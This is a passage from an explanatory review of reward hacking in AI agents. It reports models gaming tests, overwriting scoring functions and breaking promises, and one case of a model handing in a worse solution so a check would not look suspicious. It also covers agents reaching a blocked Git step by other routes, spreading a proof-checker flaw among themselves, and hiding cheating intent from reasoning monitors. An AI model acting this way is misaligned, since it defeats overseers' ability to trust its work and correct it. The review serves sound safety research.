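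EleutherAI then gave models 371 worked examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. The group suspects that reward training had so little effect on Qwen because it is less inclined to carry the habit over to new problems.

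The scale of training may also be part of the explanation, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. If a model tries a trick once in 100,000 attempts, a run of 50,000 attempts has only about a 40 per cent chance of including it at all. If the model tries it once in 1,000 attempts, the same run includes about 50 cases to reinforce. The absence of gaming in a small run is therefore weak evidence about the much larger runs at leading developers.

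OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code became more common during a training run behind an internal model, and that training then reinforced them. Both it and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents assigned to pass cybersecurity tests attacked an outside company while trying to fool the scorer. Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible.

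### Whether stronger models game more

If reward training produces gaming, and developers keep using more of it to make models more capable, stronger models might be expected to game more, but two careful measurements disagree.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for existing coding problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a function that should return 2 would pass only if it returned 3. In the main experiments, they told models in the prompt to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any test that looked wrong. Any model that passed had therefore cheated, whether by editing the test, writing code that recognised the test, or redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded.

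GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of bug-fixing tasks from real software and on 2.9 per cent of a matching set of short puzzles. Stronger models generally cheated more, except among Anthropic's models, where Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On another set of impossible puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent with a loose prompt to 1 per cent with the strict one, and o3's fell from over 85 per cent to 33. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, but no program could do both. A model that passed the tests was still following one of the two instructions, so the highest rates partly measure how models resolve a contradictory request.

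Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They set coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The researchers measured gaming as

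gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger models had smaller gaps between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. More rounds of revision didn't close the gap, and in several settings widened it.

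The two studies count different things. The memorising compiler is clearly gaming its tests, but an agent that honestly builds each database feature and then fails to make them work together also produces a gap between visible and hidden scores. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, because a correct program would pass both sets of tests. Weaker models are worse engineers, so they would have larger gaps even if they never tried to trick a test. The gap can also widen without the program getting worse, if the visible score rises while the hidden score stays the same.

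A simple model shows how capability can push the rate of cheating both ways. Suppose an agent tries the honest route first, and if that fails looks for an exploit, and if it finds one uses it half the time. The chance of cheating on a task is then

chance of failing honestly × chance of finding an exploit × 0.5

With invented figures for three agents:

| Agent | Fails honestly on ordinary tasks | Finds an exploit | Cheats on ordinary tasks | Cheats on impossible tasks |
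|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 95% | about 5% | about 48% |

The strongest agent rarely cheats on ordinary tasks because it seldom needs to. No agent can pass an impossible task honestly, so passing depends only on skill at finding exploits, and the strongest agent cheats most. This would explain why capable models tend to look worse on impossible tests. It also implies that an agent with a clean record on easy tasks will start to cheat as the tasks get harder.

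Thaman tested something close to that prediction by making the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. Shortcut use rose for all 13 models, from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. The rises for the models with the lowest rates were too small to be conclusive individually, but the pattern across all 13 was very unlikely to be chance, and it matches what Roth and colleagues found when they made text games harder. When Thaman chained tasks together, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first at which the agent could not check its own work.

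However, the model leaves out that agents sometimes take a shortcut without trying to solve the task honestly at all. One o3 run found a file of ready-made answers and copied them in two steps, where an honest solution took about eight. Agents' willingness to take shortcuts also varies far more than the fixed 0.5 suggests. On Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally capable, succeeding 88.5 and 87.9 per cent of the time, yet o3 took shortcuts in 11.8 per cent of cases and Opus in none. Skill cannot explain that difference, which presumably comes from how their developers trained them.

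Newer results are just as mixed. Rogero cites a June 2026 report from Cursor, a coding-tool company, which found that more capable models generally gamed more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor had a second model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software tasks, and the auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The same month METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. Gaming clearly persists in more capable models, but it doesn't rise with capability consistently enough to predict how the next model will behave.

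### Models that can tell they are cheating

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described cases from tests of o3 and contrasted the model with the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It instead wrote code that found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. The code also interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

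On some other tasks, o3 reliably classified its shortcut as acceptable. METR also tested whether instructions given in advance would stop the cheating, running one task 20 times with each of several prompts. In a table that Rogero reprints, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designers probably intended. When asked not to "reward hack", it planned to cheat in 70 per cent, two runs fewer than with the original wording. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench worked much better on GPT-5, but it was less effective on o3.

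The overall rates of gaming METR found were much lower than this one task suggests. Across a large collection of software tasks, o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 per cent of runs. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring program. METR thinks this access may have made the scorer easier to exploit and prompted the model to try, though the research tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks for money had the same incentive to cheat, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did.

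Byrnes had argued that a system could understand what its designers want and not do it, and he sees o3 as an example. Its ten answers of "no" count against the expectation that understanding would be enough. The case is milder than what he fears, because o3 described its cheating openly in its output, and the programs it wrote usually failed in ways that were easy to spot. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is a less reassuring case. In a test, it got access to answers it was not supposed to see, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was a single episode, but the model anticipated a human check and planned around it, which the boat could not have done.

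The METR cases challenge Turner's view more than most earlier ones do. In another of METR's examples, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always returned a perfect result. This goes beyond the ordinary specification gaming he expects and looks like tampering with the reward. Turner can still answer that a model that had often earned reward in training by getting around a checker would repeat that learned behavior without having the score as its goal. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its results on these tests.

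### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards the job, so telling them apart takes an experiment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed one at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, together with OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they change what a model believes the grader wants and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

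They could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test and act on what it thinks the testers want to see. Instead they changed the belief by further training:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one option and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership or the model's users, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turned the description into thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. These set out what each authority prefers but never show an AI acting on it, since the model might simply copy the example.
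3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents from the mirror-image world, in which the two preferences swap places.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each chose the first option.

If R is the rate at which a copy chooses that option, the measurement is

gap = R(grader wants it, other authority doesn't) − R(grader doesn't, other authority does)

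A positive gap means the model favors the grader over the second authority. The second authority addresses a problem from early trials, where a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt it because it inferred that users liked it too. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences removes that explanation.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think the training had not fully worked.

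The researchers then tested four snapshots of o3, saved at different points in a training run meant to raise its abilities, before any safety training. The preferences concerned trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, their choices changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

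In the more striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
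|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot often broke promises before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed the rate, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it fall sharply. The model's good conduct therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

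Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained two further models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. When these models chose between two ways of writing a list in code, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned. Training that rewards a specific way of cheating therefore seems to make a model attend more to its grader in general, though how much more depends on the model.

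### What the grader results do to Turner and Byrnes

The 87 per cent figure can't show whether the model passes Turner's test, under which an agent must choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, because in that condition the model could get the reward and finish the task by breaking a promise. The opposite condition comes closer to testing that choice. The late snapshot kept its promise, and so gave up the task, 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader would reward keeping the promise and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. But a decent agent would also keep its promise, so the result could reflect either reward-seeking or decency. Turner's test also covers whether the agent tries to influence the reward signal, which the model had no chance to do in this experiment.

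The results undermine a narrower version of Turner's view, in which reward training only strengthens useful habits and leaves the agent with no concern for reward itself. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn reward without having any concept of it. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. By that standard, o3 became more reward-seeking as the run went on. This is consistent with Turner's account of how training works, since his 2025 reassessment allowed that training could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model had already learned from text, but it fits his forecast less well.

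The result gives more support to Byrnes, who had attributed the decency of language models to imitation, because continued reward training made a model's honesty depend on the score. Still, the evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, on short tasks, before the safety training that a released product receives. It shows a tendency that developers then have to deal with, not how a released model behaves. The method could also mislead, since training a copy of the model on thousands of invented documents may change it in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues argue that such flaws can't easily explain why the gap grew from one snapshot to the next, because each snapshot was trained on the same documents.

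The results don't address the last step of Byrnes's argument. A model that does whatever it thinks the grader wants can't be trusted where nobody is grading, but it has no evident reason to resist its developers while they control the reward. Cohen's agent, which seizes the source of its reward, would need the same motive plus much greater foresight and a way to win. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measurement can't distinguish a model that values reward in itself from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. The second kind worries Byrnes because it would stop cooperating once the grader no longer had power over it.

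### Searches in which a language model proposes the ideas

The work described so far trains the model, but researchers have also built open-ended searches that leave it unchanged. The model writes many candidate programs, a separate program scores them, and the search builds on the promising ones. This combines the model's knowledge of human methods, learned by imitation, with the game-playing agents' freedom to keep anything that scores well.

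*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used such a search to improve a coding agent, which is a fixed language model plus the code that supplies its tools and working routine. In each of 80 rounds, the search picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reviews the record of its own failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version takes a coding benchmark and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Low scorers stay in the archive too, because a change that doesn't help at first may turn out useful later.

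The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark. The search did worse when the researchers removed the archive or when they had one unchanging agent make all the modifications. Many of the gains came from better file-editing tools and ways for the agent to review its own work, both of which its designers wanted.

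Zhang and colleagues use the benchmark score as a proxy, assuming that an agent with a higher score is a better programmer and will also be better at improving itself. They found that the new features also helped with other language models, benchmarks and tasks. A trick that only exploited one benchmark's tests probably would not carry over like that. The agents also could not change how the archive worked or how the search chose parents. The final scores don't show how many intermediate versions tried to game the benchmark.

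AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies the same approach to mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave it 67 problems, most of which ask for an object, such as an arrangement of points or shapes, that scores as well as possible on some measure. The system usually evolves programs that search for good objects, so each slow call to the language model starts a fast search through millions of candidates. It matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. One construction led Terence Tao, a co-author, to write a new paper. In another case, a second AI system turned AlphaEvolve's construction into a proof, which AlphaProof converted into a form a computer could check.

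Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the same system exploited gaps in the programs that scored it instead of solving the problem. Suppose a problem asks for a curve that stays above zero everywhere, and the scoring program checks it at 1,000 points. A curve that dips below zero between those points would pass. The system's method can't distinguish this curve from a real solution, because both raise the score.

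AlphaEvolve follows the same pattern as the Lego arm and Move 37, even though its ideas come from a model trained on human code and mathematics. Its search still found loopholes. The case gives more support to the argument that imitation keeps strategies recognisable, because a mathematician who looks at the dipping curve can see at once what is wrong with it. But someone has to look, and part of the system's appeal is how little time people need to set up a problem, usually no more than a few hours.

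## Whether designers can repair rewards as fast as agents exploit them

A mathematician who sees the dipping curve can close that loophole by making the scoring program check more points. Many researchers expect that designers can fix most bad rewards in the same way, by noticing the flaw and correcting it. Silver and Sutton's plan to adjust rewards from user feedback depends on this. Contact penalties in racing and rules for stopping training early are also repairs, but they help only if designers already have some idea where, or how far, the reward is wrong. Developers of language-model agents have tried several other repairs and have had the most practice with coding agents.

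### Closing loopholes one at a time

Developers often train coding agents on real bugs from public software projects. The agent gets a copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and a program rewards it if its own fix passes the project's tests. Most projects use Git, which stores every past version of the code. If developers copy the project carelessly, the copy can include later versions that contain the fix, so the agent can look up the answer.

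The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes agents getting around the standard fix for this hole. The team had removed the project's links to its online original and the labels that led to later versions. In later stages of reinforcement learning, agents reconnected the project to GitHub, the site that hosted it, or downloaded a fresh copy. The team couldn't cut off the network because agents need it to install software and read documentation, so it blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

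Agents trained without this blocker learned to retrieve the answers with a variety of Git commands as they became more capable. After inspecting records of the work of agents trained with it, the team judged that gaming was "effectively eliminated". The agents also learned to work for longer, going from about 50 turns per task to 130, which the team took as a sign that they were getting better at long jobs.

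This is good evidence that a simple repair can work during real training. But the people who wrote the rule also judged whether it had worked, and the rule only matches text, so an agent that assembled the web address from fragments would get past it. The Blocker in Road Runner looked just as successful until the agent found a way to die that the Blocker had not been trained on.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a similar restriction on Git, but its agents scored slightly worse when the researchers lifted it, apparently because they weren't good enough at cheating with Git commands and would have done better to solve the problem. The Qwen team's experience suggests that a more capable model would make the restriction necessary, though a developer who tested only this model might conclude that it was unnecessary.

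### Known holes that stay open

Developers understand leaked fixes about as well as any loophole, yet they keep finding them. In January 2026, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reported that another model, Qwen3-32B, tended to look up future versions when it trained on unprocessed copies. The MiMo team adopted the official fix and repeatedly confirmed that its own model didn't cheat. By October, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reported a tendency towards gaming in early experiments and called leaked solutions a recurring failure.

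In November, *Avalon-M1* (2026) reported that 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, about a fifth, still had the finished code on the project's main branch. These may not be the copies that MiMo's own developers had cleaned, but another team was preparing to train on them. The Avalon-M1 developers also found 60 environments that gave the agent some form of the reference answer, usually by accident, through feedback, error messages or tool output. One listed every hidden test by name after each failed attempt. In another, the developers had introduced the bug as an unsaved change, so one command displayed it and another undid it.

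Leaked answers can also distort the measurements that would reveal copying. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents copied existing solutions both in training and on two evaluation benchmarks. An agent that learns to look up answers will score higher on a benchmark that leaks them, and the higher score looks like progress.

A filter based on the faulty reward has the same weakness. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The models could edit both the file with their answer and the file with the test. The researchers collected 16,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, a common way to clean training data. About 1.2 per cent of those kept, fewer than 200, passed because o4-mini had cheated.

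Without these examples, two of the eight models trained with rewards learned to cheat. After learning from the examples, several more did so within 100 steps of reward training. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96 per cent of its final evaluations, almost always by rewriting the test to return "true". Llama 3.1 8B barely cheated. The result shows that a designer can remove nearly all of the bad examples and still leave enough for reward training to amplify. It doesn't show that a 1 per cent leak anywhere in training ruins a model, because every task in this experiment had the same open loophole.

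### Searching for loopholes before the agent does

Designers who wait for a trained agent to reveal a loophole can close it only after the agent has exploited it. MiMo-V2.6's developers tried to find loopholes earlier by building a "hack agent", used only to attack an environment before training. It checks known exploits and looks for new ones. The developers close the loopholes it finds, then run it again on the repaired environment. They also trained MiMo on examples made from its early cheating.

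A hack agent searches for exploits, as the trained model does, so the designers' speed depends less on how many transcripts people can read. The agent can still miss an exploit that the trained model later becomes capable of finding, and one missed exploit in any environment is enough for the trained model to use.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how quickly an exploit can spread among agents. According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 formal mathematics problems, a shared library and a public forum. They told the agents not to cheat and warned that they would catch any attempt. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, and the flaw became known through the library. Within 27 minutes, agents began getting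 the remaining problems past the checker.

The researchers sorted the agents afterwards:

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw deliberately | 9% |
| Resisted at first, then used it when others pulled ahead | 5% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |
| Refused to use it, and in some cases reported the others | 24% |

AlphaProof's strange proofs were harmless because a program checked every step, but in this case the checker was the weak point. No person could have been expected to find and close the hole in 27 minutes. However, some agents objected through a complaint channel the designers had provided, and Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, puts them at a quarter of the group. If designers act on such reports, the agents' speed can help with detection too. It is too early to rely on this, since a group of copies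 trained to cheat would presumably contain fewer objectors.

### Changing the model instead of the environment

Some repairs leave the loophole open and try to make the agent less likely to use it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested several such repairs in text versions of small grid worlds that safety researchers built for older agents. Each world has a reward the agent can see and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. One is a boat race in which the agent can collect points by stepping on and off the same arrow. GPT-5-mini did this, and wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

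Telling one Qwen model in its prompt that the goal was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, though a reasoning model from the same family scored 48 without that instruction. Reward training on the visible score widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores in models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Prompts to explore, finer-grained credit for individual actions and more randomness in the agent's choices did not close the gap. The models could already find a decent strategy at once, and they settled on it before they came across the intended one.

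Training on the visible reward was unlikely to fix performance on the hidden one. The result is more useful as a warning about general-purpose remedies, because these adjustments improve how an agent learns from its reward without giving it any new information about what the designers want.

Character training doesn't seem to be enough either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow assigned rules or to hold stated values, then used rewards to train them on coding tasks with loopholes. The character training did not prevent gaming on ImpossibleBench.

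### Rewarding approval of each step

An agent can only learn a long, roundabout trick if the reward at the end reaches back to the steps that set it up. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut that connection in *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training, each action gets credit for all the discounted rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

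immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose a language model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes the tests.

| First step | Overseer's approval | Reward at the end | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
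|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, conventional tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Tests that check almost nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Odd-looking but excellent tests | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favours empty tests because they guarantee a pass, while MONA favours careful ones. Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, and ordinary training produced lax tests. They ran another in a grid world where a camera was supposed to stop the agent after it had pushed one box into a hole, and ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera with a box. MONA training produced neither behaviour.

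The table's last row shows that MONA drops the excellent tests along with the empty ones, because the overseer doesn't see value in either in advance. It could also have dropped Move 37, unless the overseer had understood the move when AlphaGo played it. Byrnes finds the method too limiting because it recreates his dilemma about unfamiliar plans, with the overseer's judgement in place of the penalty on unfamiliarity. Designers can restore some of the agent's own foresight by letting more of the later reward through, but this also lets some of the tricks back in.

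MONA also doesn't stop an agent from fooling its overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the easier problem because the overseer can see the whole trick at once. They are probably right when overseers can judge a single step well, but less likely to be right when a step is too hard for the overseer to evaluate, such as a long proof or a large block of code.

### Telling the model that gaming is allowed

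Another repair is to limit what models learn from gaming their training, since some gaming will happen anyway. Designers need this repair because of an effect in language models called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary programs. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, though its training examples contained only code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). One interpretation is that the model learned to play a bad character, and that writing insecure code was only one of that character's behaviors.

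Specification gaming can have the same effect. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to game coding tasks from the company's own training went on to wider misconduct. According to Dubiński and colleagues, later safety training left a model that behaved well in some settings and badly in others. This makes gaming more serious than a wasted training run. Circling in a lagoon does not teach a boat-racing agent to lie, but a language model already has a concept of cheating and many examples of how cheats behave.

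MacDiarmid and colleagues' remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model in the training prompt that gaming is allowed on this task. Training strengthens a response in the situation where the model gave it, and the prompt is part of that situation. A model that games a test with permission has therefore practised following instructions, whereas one that games it after a warning not to has practised being dishonest. This explanation fits Turner's account of what training strengthens. Anthropic has used the method in training its own models.

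*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms the main pattern in separate experiments. Misalignment rose clearly when a model began to game its tasks, and models that never learned to game showed no such rise. Models that gamed with permission scored about the same as those that never gamed.

Inoculation prompting doesn't stop a model from gaming its reward during training. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, an inoculated model cheated nearly all the time in training and hardly ever once the researchers removed the prompt. This is the intended result, but a model that spends its training cheating gets little practice at the task, so developers still have to close the loopholes if they want it to learn the skill.

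*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to instil permission to game rewards as a general belief by training a model on invented documents in which gaming was compatible with good conduct. The model professed this belief when questioned directly, under hostile prompting and in debate, and it approved of its own gaming when shown it. Yet the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. A model's stated view of its own conduct can therefore be a poor guide to what it has learned from that conduct.

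Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation removes the bad character or only ties it to a cue. They trained models on insecure code and other bad examples with an inoculating prompt, and the models seemed fine on standard questions. The misconduct came back when a new prompt resembled the inoculating one in form, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

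Their small-scale experiments trained models on fixed examples instead of rewards, and most of the examples were not specification gaming. Anthropic's own training is closer to the conditions in which the side effect was smallest. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation and the other methods they tested may be worth using, since they also lowered the rate of misconduct when the cue was present.

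### Repairs that hide the problem

Misconduct that appears only under certain conditions weakens the claim that people will notice bad rewards, because they usually check by testing the model, and the tests may not trigger it. A developer who finds bad training data might dilute it with good data or train on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues also examined both of these repairs.

In one experiment on diluting bad training data, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard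 questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But with only 20 per cent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time if the prompt asked for a format that looked like code. Results were similar when they trained the model on 10,000 good conversations after the bad data. Its answers to the standard questions were clean, but it still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled programming.

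Penalising gaming directly can also hide it. A model that is about to take a shortcut tends to mention it in its written reasoning, so a second model can read the reasoning and flag the shortcut. Designers can then penalise whatever is flagged. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets out a way to test such schemes, using three environments with loopholes and a monitor trained on unrelated data. When the monitor flags an answer, the researchers either subtract reward or drop the example from training. A scheme succeeds if gaming falls while honest performance keeps improving. However, the model they train answers without any written reasoning, so the experiments can't show whether a penalty teaches a model to stop mentioning what it does.

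In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised an agent for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Someone who checked for cheating only by reading the agent's reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

The penalty itself can explain this, because it makes everything that preceded it less likely, including both the shortcut and the sentence admitting to it. Dropping the sentence is the smaller change and loses no reward from the tests. Byrnes expects a capable agent to hide its intentions deliberately, but a penalty of this kind could produce some of the same effect in a model that has no plan to deceive.

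Google's general policy is to use the alarms to find and close holes in its training environments, but to keep the alarms out of the reward. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's safety report on this policy in his review *Gemini 4 Argon* and welcomes it. He also notes that when Argon has a motive, it can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

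Developers have found it difficult to keep a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), out of the reward. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already made a smaller mistake of this kind with Opus 4.6. OpenAI's graders could also see the reasoning in some of its recent training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitoring.

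So exposure doesn't always teach concealment, and it is still unclear how much exposure it takes to do so. But these faults were in the reward itself, at companies that were looking for them, and one persisted across three models. This is evidence against the idea that designers notice bad rewards quickly. Nobody could have seen these errors by watching the models work, as the boat's designers could by watching it circle.

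Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a good substitute for watching it. The Decoder reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates leading models. When the institute asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited, they didn't reliably admit these attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misread the rules.

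### What published rates of cheating can show

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often leading models game their tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates, each measured across the same 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
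| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Gray Swan funds these evaluations itself and controls the findings, so they are more useful than the rates developers publish about their own models.

The highest gaming rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest, which is strong evidence that training capable models with rewards doesn't have to produce heavy gaming. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, and it gamed the least. Whatever its developers did, others could presumably do something similar, but we can't tell from the rates what that was. A model might score well because its developers repaired the problem, either by closing more loopholes or by training it against gaming afterwards. It might also score well without any repair, because it recognises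 when it is being tested.

Low rates of gaming still add up. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers should aim for "very close to 0%", because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. An agent that met 100 a day and took each with a probability of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one that day. The average can also hide where the gaming happens. If the 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent but be unsafe to use on work like that one scenario.

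The ranking also depends on the test. In October the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published CheatBench, its own measure of cheating. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best, cheating 11 per cent of the time, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Gemini and DeepSeek cheated 75 per cent of the time and Grok 78 per cent. Both tests put Grok and Gemini models near the bottom, so the differences between developers are probably real. How often each model cheats is much less certain, since Opus 5.5 scored almost three times as high on one test as on the other. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

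Neither test can measure gaming that its designers didn't think of, because they can't count how often a model uses a loophole unless they know about it, or at least know what using it looks like. If a developer trains against the familiar kinds of gaming, the model's score will fall whether or not the model has become less inclined to cheat in general. Similarly, nobody could tell from KataGo's record that it was weak to rings of stones until somebody trained an adversary to look for weaknesses.

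Models also respond to signs that someone is testing them. OpenAI has found that its models reason more often about how a task is graded or overseen, which it calls metagaming, in safety tests, ability tests and games. This isn't harmful in itself, but a model has to do it before it can deliberately get around a safeguard. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affect whether it games a task. A low rate of gaming from such a model could mean only that it expected the grader to catch it.

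A fairer test of a repair would keep some kinds of exploit secret from the developers making the repair. EleutherAI had already split its 26 planted exploits in half, so developers could train a model to avoid 13 of them, and testers could count how often it used the other 13.
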